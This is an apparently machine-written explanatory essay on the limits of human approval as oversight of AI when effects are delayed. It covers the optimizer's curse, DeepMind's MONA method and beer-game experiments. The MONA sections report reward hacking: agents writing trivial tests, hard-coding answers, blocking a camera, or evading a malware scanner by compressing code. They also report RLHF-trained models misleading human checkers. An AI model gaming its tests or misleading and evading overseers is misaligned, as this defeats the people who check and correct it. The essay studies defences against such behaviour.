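# Why human approval of an AI's proposed interventions fails when outcomes are delayed or indirect

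## What an overseer must predict before approving an action

Many AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to a computer's files and command line, edits and runs programs. Other systems suggest treatments to doctors or policies to officials. A common safeguard is to make the system propose each action and wait for a person to allow it. That person is the overseer. The term also includes a system that decides on a person's behalf and anyone whose ratings of proposals are used to train an AI. The overseer gives or withholds approval, which is a judgement on a proposed action made before anyone knows its effects.

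An overseer must predict both what will happen if a proposed action goes ahead and what would happen if it did not. This is harder than marking an exam, because the teacher has the finished work while the overseer has a description of something that has not happened. The difference between the two predicted outcomes is the action's treatment effect. It matters most for interventions, which aim to change the course of a system such as a patient, an economy or an ecosystem, because such systems also change on their own. For example, a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it.

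An overseer who reviews an action after it has happened may still have to predict its result. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a scheme under which Utah, in October 2026, allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The physician can stop a prescription only in the first stage. Acne creams take weeks to work, so a physician who reads a prescription the day after it was issued still has to predict how the patient's skin will respond. A rating based on that prediction is foresight feedback, whereas hindsight feedback comes from a rater who has seen a real or simulated outcome.

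### The approval-directed agent

In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed an AI agent that chooses actions by predicting its overseer's judgement. The agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. The usual alternative is a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever it predicts will lead to the best outcome, so somebody has to specify what "best" means. Christiano argued that errors in that specification are dangerous because an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the problem. He thought an inattentive overseer in his own design would merely end up with a mediocre agent.

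Christiano acknowledged that Arthur, the AI, would miss some good actions because it acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, its overseer. In chess, it plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, so it would not make a sacrifice that wins the game fifteen moves later if Hugh couldn't calculate that far ahead. But Christiano argued that Hugh doesn't need to foresee the whole future. If one of two boxes holds a diamond, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it given everything Arthur knows, and other AI systems could help him make that judgment. This argument depends heavily on whether they can give an overseer as much knowledge as the AI has, which he left open.

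Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, formalized the idea for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps, but approval already takes an action's later consequences into account, so their agent looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest expected approval. Their theoretical results assume that the overseer knows the environment well enough for the most approved action to be the one with the best long-run return. In their main experiment, an agent gathered apples in a simulated room and could also push around the objects that recorded its score. A standard agent tampered with the score in 78% of episodes. The better of their two approval-based agents did so in 6%, no more often than an agent trained on rewards it could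 not tamper with. However, the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment shows how well approval works when the overseer has excellent foresight. MONA, a later training method, also depends on foresight because it rewards an AI partly on the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be.

### Delay and indirectness

Delay and indirectness are separate features of an action that make its outcome hard to forecast. Delay is the simpler of the two. A delayed outcome appears only after the overseer has approved the action, and often after many later approvals. Even with one cause and one effect, a gardener who plants tulip bulbs in October doesn't find out until April whether they were any good.

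An indirect effect reaches its target through at least one intermediate cause. For example, a householder who seals the draughts in an old house lowers the heating bill but also traps radon, a radioactive gas that seeps up from the ground. *The application of system dynamics modelling to environmental health decision-making and policy* gives British homes as a case where tighter building raised people's exposure to radon. The gas does not take long to build up, but the householder misses the effect because it depends on the exchange of air between the house and the outdoors, which people don't think about when they seal draughts. The same review describes a far worse case in South East Asia, where people dug wells to escape the diarrhoea caused by dirty surface water. The wells led to the largest exposure of a population to arsenic in groundwater in history. This harm was delayed as well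 as indirect, because arsenic poisoning takes years to show.

*Modeling the dynamics of complex systems* gives a structural reason why delays are common. Much of what people want to change is an accumulation, such as the pollutant in a lake, the size of a workforce, or trust in an institution. Accumulations change only through what flows in and out, so an intervention that alters the flow shifts the total gradually. The first shift often sets off reactions that counteract it.

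Delay deprives an overseer of evidence at the moment of decision and then of feedback to learn from. Someone who approves twenty actions a day, each of which takes ninety days to show its effect, will have approved 1,800 of them before the first result comes in, and a mistaken belief about the first could have affected many of the rest. Often the result never reaches the person who decided. Swedish officials interviewed for *Anticipatory governance for social-ecological resilience* described monitoring programmes that were too limited to link planning, action and follow-up, and the lack of feedback over time was among the most serious problems in the study. Slow ecological processes can't explain a lack of follow-up in software, yet only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of people who work with coding agents, logged or audited what their agents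 had done.

When effects are indirect, the main problem is that an overseer cannot tell which action caused which outcome. If sales fall in April, the cause may be January's price rise, February's advertisement or the weather. Delay makes this worse because more actions occur before the outcome appears. Indirect effects are also harder to predict. An overseer who is 90% sure of each of four links in a causal chain, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 66% sure that the action will produce the effect.

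Prediction is still possible when outcomes are delayed. A gardener who has never grown tulips can rely on the packet, which draws on the experience of thousands of other growers. Delay hurts most where no one has kept a record of similar actions. Overseers also need records for calibration, the match between how confident forecasters are and how often they are right. Where the real outcome is too far off, a surrogate such as tumour size in place of survival can provide some of the missing feedback, but it may be the wrong thing to measure.

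### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

An overseer can approve a harmful action or refuse a useful one, and the second mistake is harder to detect. If an overseer wrongly refuses a medical treatment, for example, the patient goes on as before and no one learns that the treatment would have worked. A wrong approval produces a bad outcome that somebody may eventually notice. Overseers who learn only from visible results will therefore tend to refuse more often over time.

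Refusing an AI's proposals has a serious downside when the AI knows more than its overseer. Christiano has used the example of an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a particular way and justifies it with physics that no person can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up everything the AI could do that people do not understand. A count of wrong approvals is therefore useless on its own, because an overseer can bring it to zero by refusing everything.

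### The best-looking of ten proposals

Even an unbiased overseer will be disappointed on average, and a small model shows by how much. An AI drafts ten proposals whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 is the value of doing nothing. The overseer's estimate of each proposal is its true value plus a normally distributed error that has mean 0 and is independent of that value. The AI offers the proposal with the highest estimate.

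Variances of independent quantities add up, so the estimates have a variance of 1 + error variance. Of that total, only the 1 reflects real differences between proposals. With normal distributions, the best guess at a proposal's value is the same fraction of its estimate:

E[value | estimate] = estimate / (1 + error variance)

The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.539 standard deviations above the mean. If the error has standard deviation 1, the estimates have standard deviation √2, or 1.414, so the highest estimate averages 1.539 × 1.414 = 2.18. The true value of that option averages half as much, 1.09. If the error has standard deviation 3, the estimates have standard deviation √10, or 3.162. The highest estimate then averages 4.87, and the true value of that option averages a tenth as much, 0.49.

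| Number of proposals | Standard deviation of the error | Winner looks worth | Winner is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 1 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 3 | 6.46 | 0.65 |

An overseer who forecasts poorly will see a higher predicted value for the proposal that ranks first. Considering more proposals improves the actual outcome a little, but it raises the overseer's expectations faster.

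Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. For a choice among three options, their 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart, and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original article gave 0.22 for the middle case because of a simulation error.

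Their remedy is to discount each estimate according to how unreliable it is, using the formula above or a more elaborate version of it. This can reverse a choice. A quick, direct action that looks worth 2, with an error of 1, has an expected value of 1. A slow, indirect one that looks worth 4, with an error of 3, has an expected value of 0.4. But the overseer must know the size of the error to apply the discount, and people learn that by comparing old estimates with results, which they can't do while the results are delayed. An overseer who believes the error is 1 when it is really 3 will mark the 4.87 down to 2.43 and still receive only 0.49 on average.

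The same model covers both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Suppose the overseer sees one proposal at a time and approves any that looks better than nothing. With an error of 1, a quarter of the decisions are wrong, and with an error of 3 about 40% are, split evenly between the two kinds of mistake. The decision is harder when most proposals are bad. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and found that, after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of the new versions were improvements. If the average proposal is worth −1, about 16% of proposals are useful, and the rule Hu and Tang give for such cases sets the approval threshold at the error variance, which is the square of the error. With an error of 1, the overseer should approve anything that looks worth more than 1. With an error of 3, the threshold is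 9, and fewer than one proposal in a thousand looks worth that much. An overseer who forecasts this poorly and accounts for it must therefore refuse almost everything, including nearly all of the useful proposals.

### When the AI learns what looks good

The errors so far have been random, and selecting among estimates with random errors is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian discounting deals with it in principle. It also does limited damage. In the table, the winner is always worth more than an average proposal, though this depends partly on the bell curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if large errors are common enough compared with large true values, stronger selection first stops helping and then does harm.

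An AI trained on approval can also learn what makes a proposal look good to the overseer. If it makes every proposal look better by 2, the choice among the ten stays the same, but proposals that should fall short of the overseer's threshold for approval can now pass it. If it can make any proposal look good, whatever its value, the overseer's estimate carries no information about value. The chosen proposal is then worth 0 on average, or less if the features that impress the overseer reduce its value. Discounting for random error does not fix this, because the error now depends on what the AI has learnt.

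*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated deliberate manipulation of the measure as a future problem because its models were too weak for it. But training can lead models to mislead people without any deliberate plan. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on rewards that imitated human judgements, then asked people to check the models' answers. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long text and ten minutes to check a computer program. After training, they accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, while correctness hardly changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept as right, rose from 41% to 65%. These evaluators had the text and could run the programs, so with more time they could have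 caught the errors. An overseer cannot check a delayed outcome before approving the action, however long the deadline.

### Three levels at which to test a tool

Simulations, forecasting aids and explanations are all meant to help the overseer, and researchers can test whether they do at three levels. The lowest level is prediction, where researchers test whether the tool makes people's forecasts more accurate and whether it brings their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

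At the next level, the approval decision, a fair test needs good proposals as well as bad ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to approve or deny twelve actions requested by a software agent. The researchers analyzed unsafe and legitimate requests separately. Two of the interfaces presented the same facts in different arrangements, so any difference in decisions between those two would come from the arrangement. Such a study requires the researchers to know which requests deserve approval, and they can because they wrote the cases.

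The highest level is the outcome itself, whether patients, ecosystems or programs end up better off. Tests at this level are slow and expensive for the same reasons that approval is hard, and results from the lower levels can't establish whether outcomes improve. For example, someone who revises their estimate of a harmful action's effect from −1 to a more accurate −3 has made a better prediction, but would have refused the action either way. Better rules for single decisions can also fail to improve the result of a series of decisions. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, some of them built to correct for the winner's curse, but over whole runs none of them beat keeping whichever version scored higher. This may be because the loop reused the same test questions. A version that had won partly by luck kept its inflated score, which later versions had to beat, so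 the simple rule may already have been stricter than it looked.

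## Training an AI on what its overseer expects to work

Reinforcement learning can lead an AI to strategies its trainers would never have thought of. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. Nobody needed to understand the move in advance, because the rules of Go determine who wins. But when a reward only roughly captures what people want, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or just exploit a flaw in the reward, and an overseer often can't tell which.

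Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains an AI to follow only plans that make sense to its overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *MONA* (January 2025). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour that takes at least two steps, none of them enough on its own. For example, a cleaning robot might tape over its dirt sensor and then stop cleaning. The tape earns nothing by itself, and if the robot stopped cleaning without it, the sensor would detect the dirt.

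When developers notice reward hacking, they usually change the reward function so that it no longer rewards the behaviour. This fails when nobody notices the hacking, so MONA is designed to remove the AI's incentive to hack, whether or not the overseer could detect it.

### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI in situation s learns to take the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

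Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the steps that follow, E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The second part of the formula makes the AI plan. If taping over the sensor earns nothing today but adds 5 points tomorrow, training credits the taping with those 5 points, and the robot learns to do it.

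Myopic optimization deletes the second part. The AI then learns to take whatever action earns the most immediately, which makes it useless for most long tasks. It would have no reason to write an outline before an essay, for example, unless the outline itself earned a reward. MONA therefore adds a forecast by the overseer:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The immediate reward is r_I. The approval reward, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must assign r_A without seeing what the action led to. Writing an outline earns approval because the overseer expects it to help, while taping over a sensor earns none.

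Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to prepare later hacks. They use a causal influence diagram, a chart of which quantities affect which others. An AI has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something its training maximizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, chains run from today's action through every later state of the world to every later reward. In MONA, the objective for today's action includes only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so the chains end there. An AI therefore gains nothing by taping over the sensor to set up a later reward, even if it knows how.

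The overseer doesn't have to anticipate each trick. Suppose an AI that earns money using a computer starts sending out malicious code, and a simple scanner catches it. If developers penalize the AI for each detection and train it in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression would help only if it made the action look more useful to the overseer, and there is no reason it should.

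Ignoring later rewards does not necessarily make an AI less capable. If the approval equals each action's true future value under the best possible strategy, MONA finds that strategy. If it equals each action's value assuming a human expert takes over afterwards, the AI does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can improve on the expert's choice. Both results, however, require exact forecasts. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less reward than an ordinary one, and they doubt that it could find a move like AlphaGo's, whose value surprised people. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and patch most of those systems' hacking.

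### What an AI can still gain in one step

Under MONA, an AI still has a reason to mislead its overseer within a single step, because approval is part of what it maximizes. The language models that Wen and colleagues studied learned to mislead people within single replies without anyone intending it, and MONA would not have prevented this. Letting the AI explain its proposal may help the overseer forecast more accurately, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to persuade.

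Tired overseers make the problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how an overseer who has stopped paying attention may accept any plan with a fluent explanation. Training on such approvals reinforces the conditions that weakened the overseer's judgement. No experiment supports this argument about what could happen, but it follows directly from including approval in the training objective.

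In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept this weakness because they assume that a single action is easier to evaluate than a long plan, and that hacks which fit into one step are usually less dangerous. Designers can help by choosing how much an AI may do in one step, which could be a single click or a whole day's work. The right size is the largest that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and it may be very small for a very capable AI.

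Later steps can also correct an overseer's mistake. In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah gave the example of an AI booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the menu appears, and the overseer can approve going back. This works because the mistake shows up on the next screen. Digging one of the wells that exposed people to arsenic was also a single step, but the harm took years to show, and making the step smaller would not have made the harm easier to foresee. Short steps help when the difficulty comes from a long sequence of actions, but they don't help much when one action has a slow effect.

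### An AI that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. Then it wrote the program. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered difficult cases. The reward for the program was mainly the share of these tests it passed. This setup resembles one in which people rely on an AI to help define success on a project they can only partly check.

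The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose the model can write easy or hard tests, all correct, and that its programs pass every easy test but only 60% of the hard ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, easy tests give a total reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and hard tests give 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so the model learns to write easy ones. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.1 either way.

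The two methods used the same rewards but produced very different programs. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was asked to sort a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

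This is good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to hack. It is weaker evidence that approval can teach an AI to plan well, because the approval did not depend on whether the tests covered difficult cases. The MONA agent's more varied tests probably came from habits the model already had. The researchers had also told the model it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

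The agent sometimes found a hack that needed only one step. It wrote a program with a long list of if-statements that gave the expected answer to each test. MONA does not prevent one-step hacks, but a penalty for long programs removed the reward advantage of this one.

Another experiment used simulated loan applications. Ordinary training produced an agent whose decisions depended on applicants' nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality.

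### A box in front of the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed for longer plans and less accurate overseers. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box is always worth the extra steps, because the agent can take at most 50 steps and so loses at most half a point.

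Farquhar and colleagues calculated the overseer's approval instead of asking people for it. They wrote a corrected scoring rule that subtracts a point for the second box, found the best strategy under that rule, and used the value of each position under that strategy as a perfect forecast. Trained with this forecast, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera. In a version with a neural network, MONA also corrected an agent that initially hacked every time.

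To represent a poorer overseer, the researchers added random errors to the forecasts. Agents that relied on these forecasts after one step often failed at the task. Agents with a somewhat longer horizon, which added up the actual rewards for several steps before using the forecast, did better. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking, but extending it further brought the hacking back. Longer horizons remained safe when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera.

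An agent trained without approval hacked less than one trained on approval with very large errors, presumably because a random error can make a step towards blocking the camera look valuable. However, the agent without approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

The result with noisy forecasts is encouraging, but a real overseer would struggle to use it. The researchers could identify the good horizons because they knew the true score and could see which agents were cheating. An overseer who cannot detect hacking cannot tell that a horizon is too long, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess. The forecast errors were also random and averaged zero, whereas people's errors are often biased in one direction. An overseer who always overrates quick results, for example, will reward the same mistake thousands of times. A longer horizon helps only if the agent reaches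 the real consequences within it.

### Six sources of approval

The method used to produce the approval determines how much protection is left. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, which the table lists roughly from safest to least safe. Methods lower in the table let the AI learn more strategies and tend to raise its measured reward, but some of that reward may come from hacks.

| Source of approval | What the AI can gain from | Main drawback |
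|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Actions that would help the overseer do it | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the AI continues | Actions whose usefulness the overseer can see | Rules out good plans that the overseer does not understand |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | Actions whose usefulness the predictor can see | The overseer may not know why the forecast is high |
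| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and rates the result | Actions that lead the overseer to a high score | The AI can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly anything that raises the simulated score | Prevents only hacks that rely on features missing from the simulator |
| The AI finishes the task for real | Anything that raises the real score | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

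They expect the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness to be the right kind of approval in many cases. Predicting usefulness is easier for the overseer than predicting how they would finish the task, since people can often judge a plan that they could not have produced or carried out. The experiments with language models used this kind of approval, with another language model making the predictions.

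A prediction market lets people bet on future events and treats the price as a forecast. Traders might well foresee more than one overseer could, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah count such a market as an acceptable source of approval. But they warn that traders may correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack. In the gridworld, traders could see that putting a box in front of the camera is the first step towards scoring twice. The overseer would see only a high price, approve the move and so train the AI to cheat.

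Asking the traders a better question might not solve this. A market has to pay out on something people can measure, and if that is the recorded score, the price includes whatever part of the score comes from cheating. Computing approval by playing out the rest of the task has a similar defect, and hacking returned when the researchers tried it. An overseer with poor foresight would naturally turn to markets and simulations for help, but the better these tools predict the measured outcome, the more closely training on their forecasts resembles the ordinary reinforcement learning that MONA is supposed to replace.

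### Who should make the forecast?

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that training on approval requires the human, rather than the AI, to predict which actions will work. AlphaGo's developers only needed a rule for who had won, and the program learned which moves led to victory. If they had needed to know in advance how good every move was, Ngo argued, AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to build. Similarly, when an AI sends an email, an overseer using ordinary reinforcement learning can wait to reward it until the reply shows whether the email was any good, but an overseer training on approval has to judge the email before the reply comes.

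Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, replied that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on it. Ordinary training leaves that prediction to the AI, but people can't yet trust an AI to choose actions for the reasons they would want. A human therefore has to make the prediction, perhaps with the AI's help.

The strength of Shah's reply depends on the delay. Ngo had already accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades would need to include predictions, but he expected many consequences to appear within minutes. If they do, the overseer can wait for them, and the only good reason to ignore them is that the AI may have manipulated them. The overseer cannot wait decades for an outcome, so Shah is right that somebody must forecast slow outcomes. But his reply does not show whether people can forecast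 them well enough to train a useful AI.

Ngo also doubted that approval makes an AI safer. For any approval function M, he showed, there is an ordinary reward that favours exactly the same behaviour:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

This reward is the approval of the current action minus the discounted approval of the best action a′ available in the next situation, s′. When an AI adds up these rewards over time and always takes the best next action, the later terms cancel and leave only the approval of its first action. An AI trained on approval could therefore make the same long-term plans as one trained in the ordinary way. Ngo noted that this equivalence holds only if the AI can't influence the training process. The agents in DeepMind's experiments could influence it by writing easy tests or blocking the camera, and MONA's advantage appears in exactly those cases.

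But an AI may be able to influence an overseer's predictions too. Ngo imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda, which might persuade the overseer just as the finished novel would. The overseer could avoid this by predicting only vaguely, but vague predictions wouldn't be enough to train an AI to build a rocket, where the choice of a bolt may matter months later.

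Shah thought the main benefit of approval was that a small error in it probably wouldn't push an AI towards a catastrophic strategy, whereas a small error in an ordinary reward could. He pointed to an AI that played a boat-racing game by going round in circles to collect points. A person approving each action would not have approved of this. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could also have stopped it under ordinary training.

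Their deeper disagreement was about how people judge actions. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and that an overseer could be more capable than the AI, for instance by spending longer on each decision and using other AI systems. Ngo thought people naturally think in terms of outcomes, so an overseer training a capable AI would have to predict and rate the consequences of each action. If he is right, approval can be no better than the overseer's forecasts.

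Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that MONA offers no guarantees, citing Ngo's arguments. Each step in a series might look best to the overseer, yet the series could still end in a hack. An AI could also have goals that differ from its rewards, and take a single step that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA gives it no incentive to do so, but doesn't make it impossible.

### Approval from a trained model

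Reinforcement learning can take millions of steps, far more than a person could rate, so a practical version of MONA would probably need a model that has learned to give approval. In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, made a first attempt at this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples from the gridworld, one to estimate the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. Heath then used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval.

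For comparison, Heath used the results DeepMind had released with its code. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. Exact approval reduced hacking to 0% and raised the intended behaviour to 99.9%. Heath's best run with learned approval also had no hacking, but produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. The agent usually did neither, and an agent that can't push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence that hacking requires.

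The low success rate may be due more to short training than to poor approval. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps (1,536 for the best run), compared with about a million in DeepMind's, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might make the agent competent, or it might bring the hacking back. Heath also tested only one environment, Camera Dropbox, whose hack is well known. The classifiers learned from examples of that hack, so somebody had to recognize it beforehand, and MONA is meant to make that unnecessary.

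Neither study used people as overseers, and no published test of MONA seems to have done so. This gap is common in research on learning from human feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on anyone other than themselves. The same paper reports an experiment in which people rated short stretches of an AI's behaviour. Unlike simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to stretches that had earned similar rewards. Some of those differences may reflect things that people care about but the reward leaves out, so adding random errors to a perfect forecast is a poor imitation of a human overseer.

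## Experiments in which people manage simulated systems

DeepMind's simulated overseers made random errors, but people who manage slow systems tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Researchers have studied these mistakes since the 1970s by putting people in charge of simulated businesses, fisheries and pastures. Simulations let researchers set the length of a delay or the strength of a side effect and calculate how well a manager could have done. Researchers can also rerun twenty years of a simulated fishery with a different quota, which is impossible with a real one.

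Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, gave each participant the simple task of keeping a firm's inventory steady while sales varied at random. Versions of the task differed in how long a production decision took to affect inventory and in how strongly production affected sales. Such a side effect might occur if a town's main employer hired more workers and they spent their wages on its goods. People did well in the easiest versions and worse as the delay grew longer and the side effect stronger.

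Diehl and Sterman compared the participants with an optimal rule and with a passive rule that made no attempt to correct the inventory. In the harder versions, many people did worse than the passive rule, so their corrections made the system less stable. An overseer in that position would do better to refuse every proposed correction. The evidence on side effects is somewhat firmer than the evidence on delay. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), which describes a forerunner of this experiment, found that stronger feedback hurt performance but could not show that longer delays did.

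### Correcting the same gap three times

A delay can turn sensible decisions into a bad result. For example, a shopkeeper has 80 crates in stock and wants 100. Customers buy 10 a week, the shop has been ordering 10 a week, and each order takes three weeks to arrive. The shopkeeper orders 30 crates, 10 to replace the week's sales and 20 to close the gap.

A week later the stock is still 80, because the latest delivery was one of the old orders of 10. The shopkeeper orders 30 again, and does the same the week after. All three orders include the same 20 missing crates, so the stock rises to 80 + 3 × 20 = 140. A shopkeeper who counted the crates already on order would have ordered the extra 20 only once.

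| Week | Stock if the shopkeeper ignores orders under way | Order | Stock if the shopkeeper counts them | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 120 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 140 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 7 | 140 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 9 | 120 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 11 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 13 | 80 | 30 | 100 | 10 |

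Because the first shopkeeper has ordered nothing for six weeks, the shop's stock falls to 80 crates by week 13, and the cycle starts again. It repeats every 11 weeks for as long as the shopkeeper follows the rule, although customers buy exactly 10 crates every week.

Most people fall somewhere between these two shopkeepers. Their orders follow a rule of the form

order = expected sales + (target − stock) − β × (extra crates already on order)

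where β is the share of the extra orders that the manager takes into account. The first shopkeeper has a β of 0 and the second a β of 1. With a β of 0.34, the stock would peak at about 122.

Suppose an AI proposes these orders and the shopkeeper only approves them. Each order of 30 looks correct to anyone who sees the stock, the target and the weekly sales. Reviewing the orders one at a time would not reveal the mistake unless the shopkeeper also had a list of what was already on its way.

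### The beer game

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) estimated an average β of 0.34 for people playing the beer distribution game. Four players run a supply chain with a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order from the next player up the chain, while the factory decides how much to brew. Beer takes several weeks to arrive. A case in storage costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar, and the team tries to keep its total costs low.

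The only outside disturbance in the game is a rise in customers' purchases from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5, where they stay for the rest of the game. Yet inventories ran out along the whole chain, players ordered more and more, and then the beer arrived all at once. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, a rise seven times as large as the rise in customers' purchases. Players' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule whose settings Sterman had optimized by computer. The rule used no information that the players lacked.

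The rule he fitted to each player resembles the one above, except that a player may try to close only part of the gap each week. It accounted for 71% of the variation in a typical player's orders. Only 5 of the 44 players took into account more than two-thirds of the orders they had placed but not yet received. One team's factory manager ignored these orders completely and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall every week. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week when the distributor's had risen only to 20. On another team, the distributor's orders were more erratic, but the factory manager counted everything on order and so damped the swings.

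Afterwards Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a large wave, and some refused to believe the true figures. The players had caused the wave themselves but blamed the customers, and many thought better demand forecasts would have helped. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast does not stop managers from ordering too much if they ignore orders that have not yet arrived. People who misidentify the cause of a bad result will learn the wrong lesson, so experience alone may not improve their judgement.

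The players might have had a good reason to over-order if they didn't trust their partners to behave sensibly. Dogan and Sterman, in *When Less Leads to More*, analyzed games that partly removed this reason. Customers bought 4 cases every week, and all the players knew this before they started. Orders still oscillated and grew larger up the chain. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes experiments by Croson and Donohue in which letting players see one another's inventories reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them.

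### Difficulties without any delay

Some of the trouble comes from a more basic misunderstanding of how things accumulate. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes, and asked them when the store had been fullest and emptiest.

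The store fills up as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the lines for arrivals and departures cross, at minute 13. Finding this point takes no arithmetic, but only 44% of the students got it right. Only 31% could tell when the store was emptiest, although about 95% could read the individual lines correctly. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, which is when the number of people inside is growing fastest but hasn't yet peaked.

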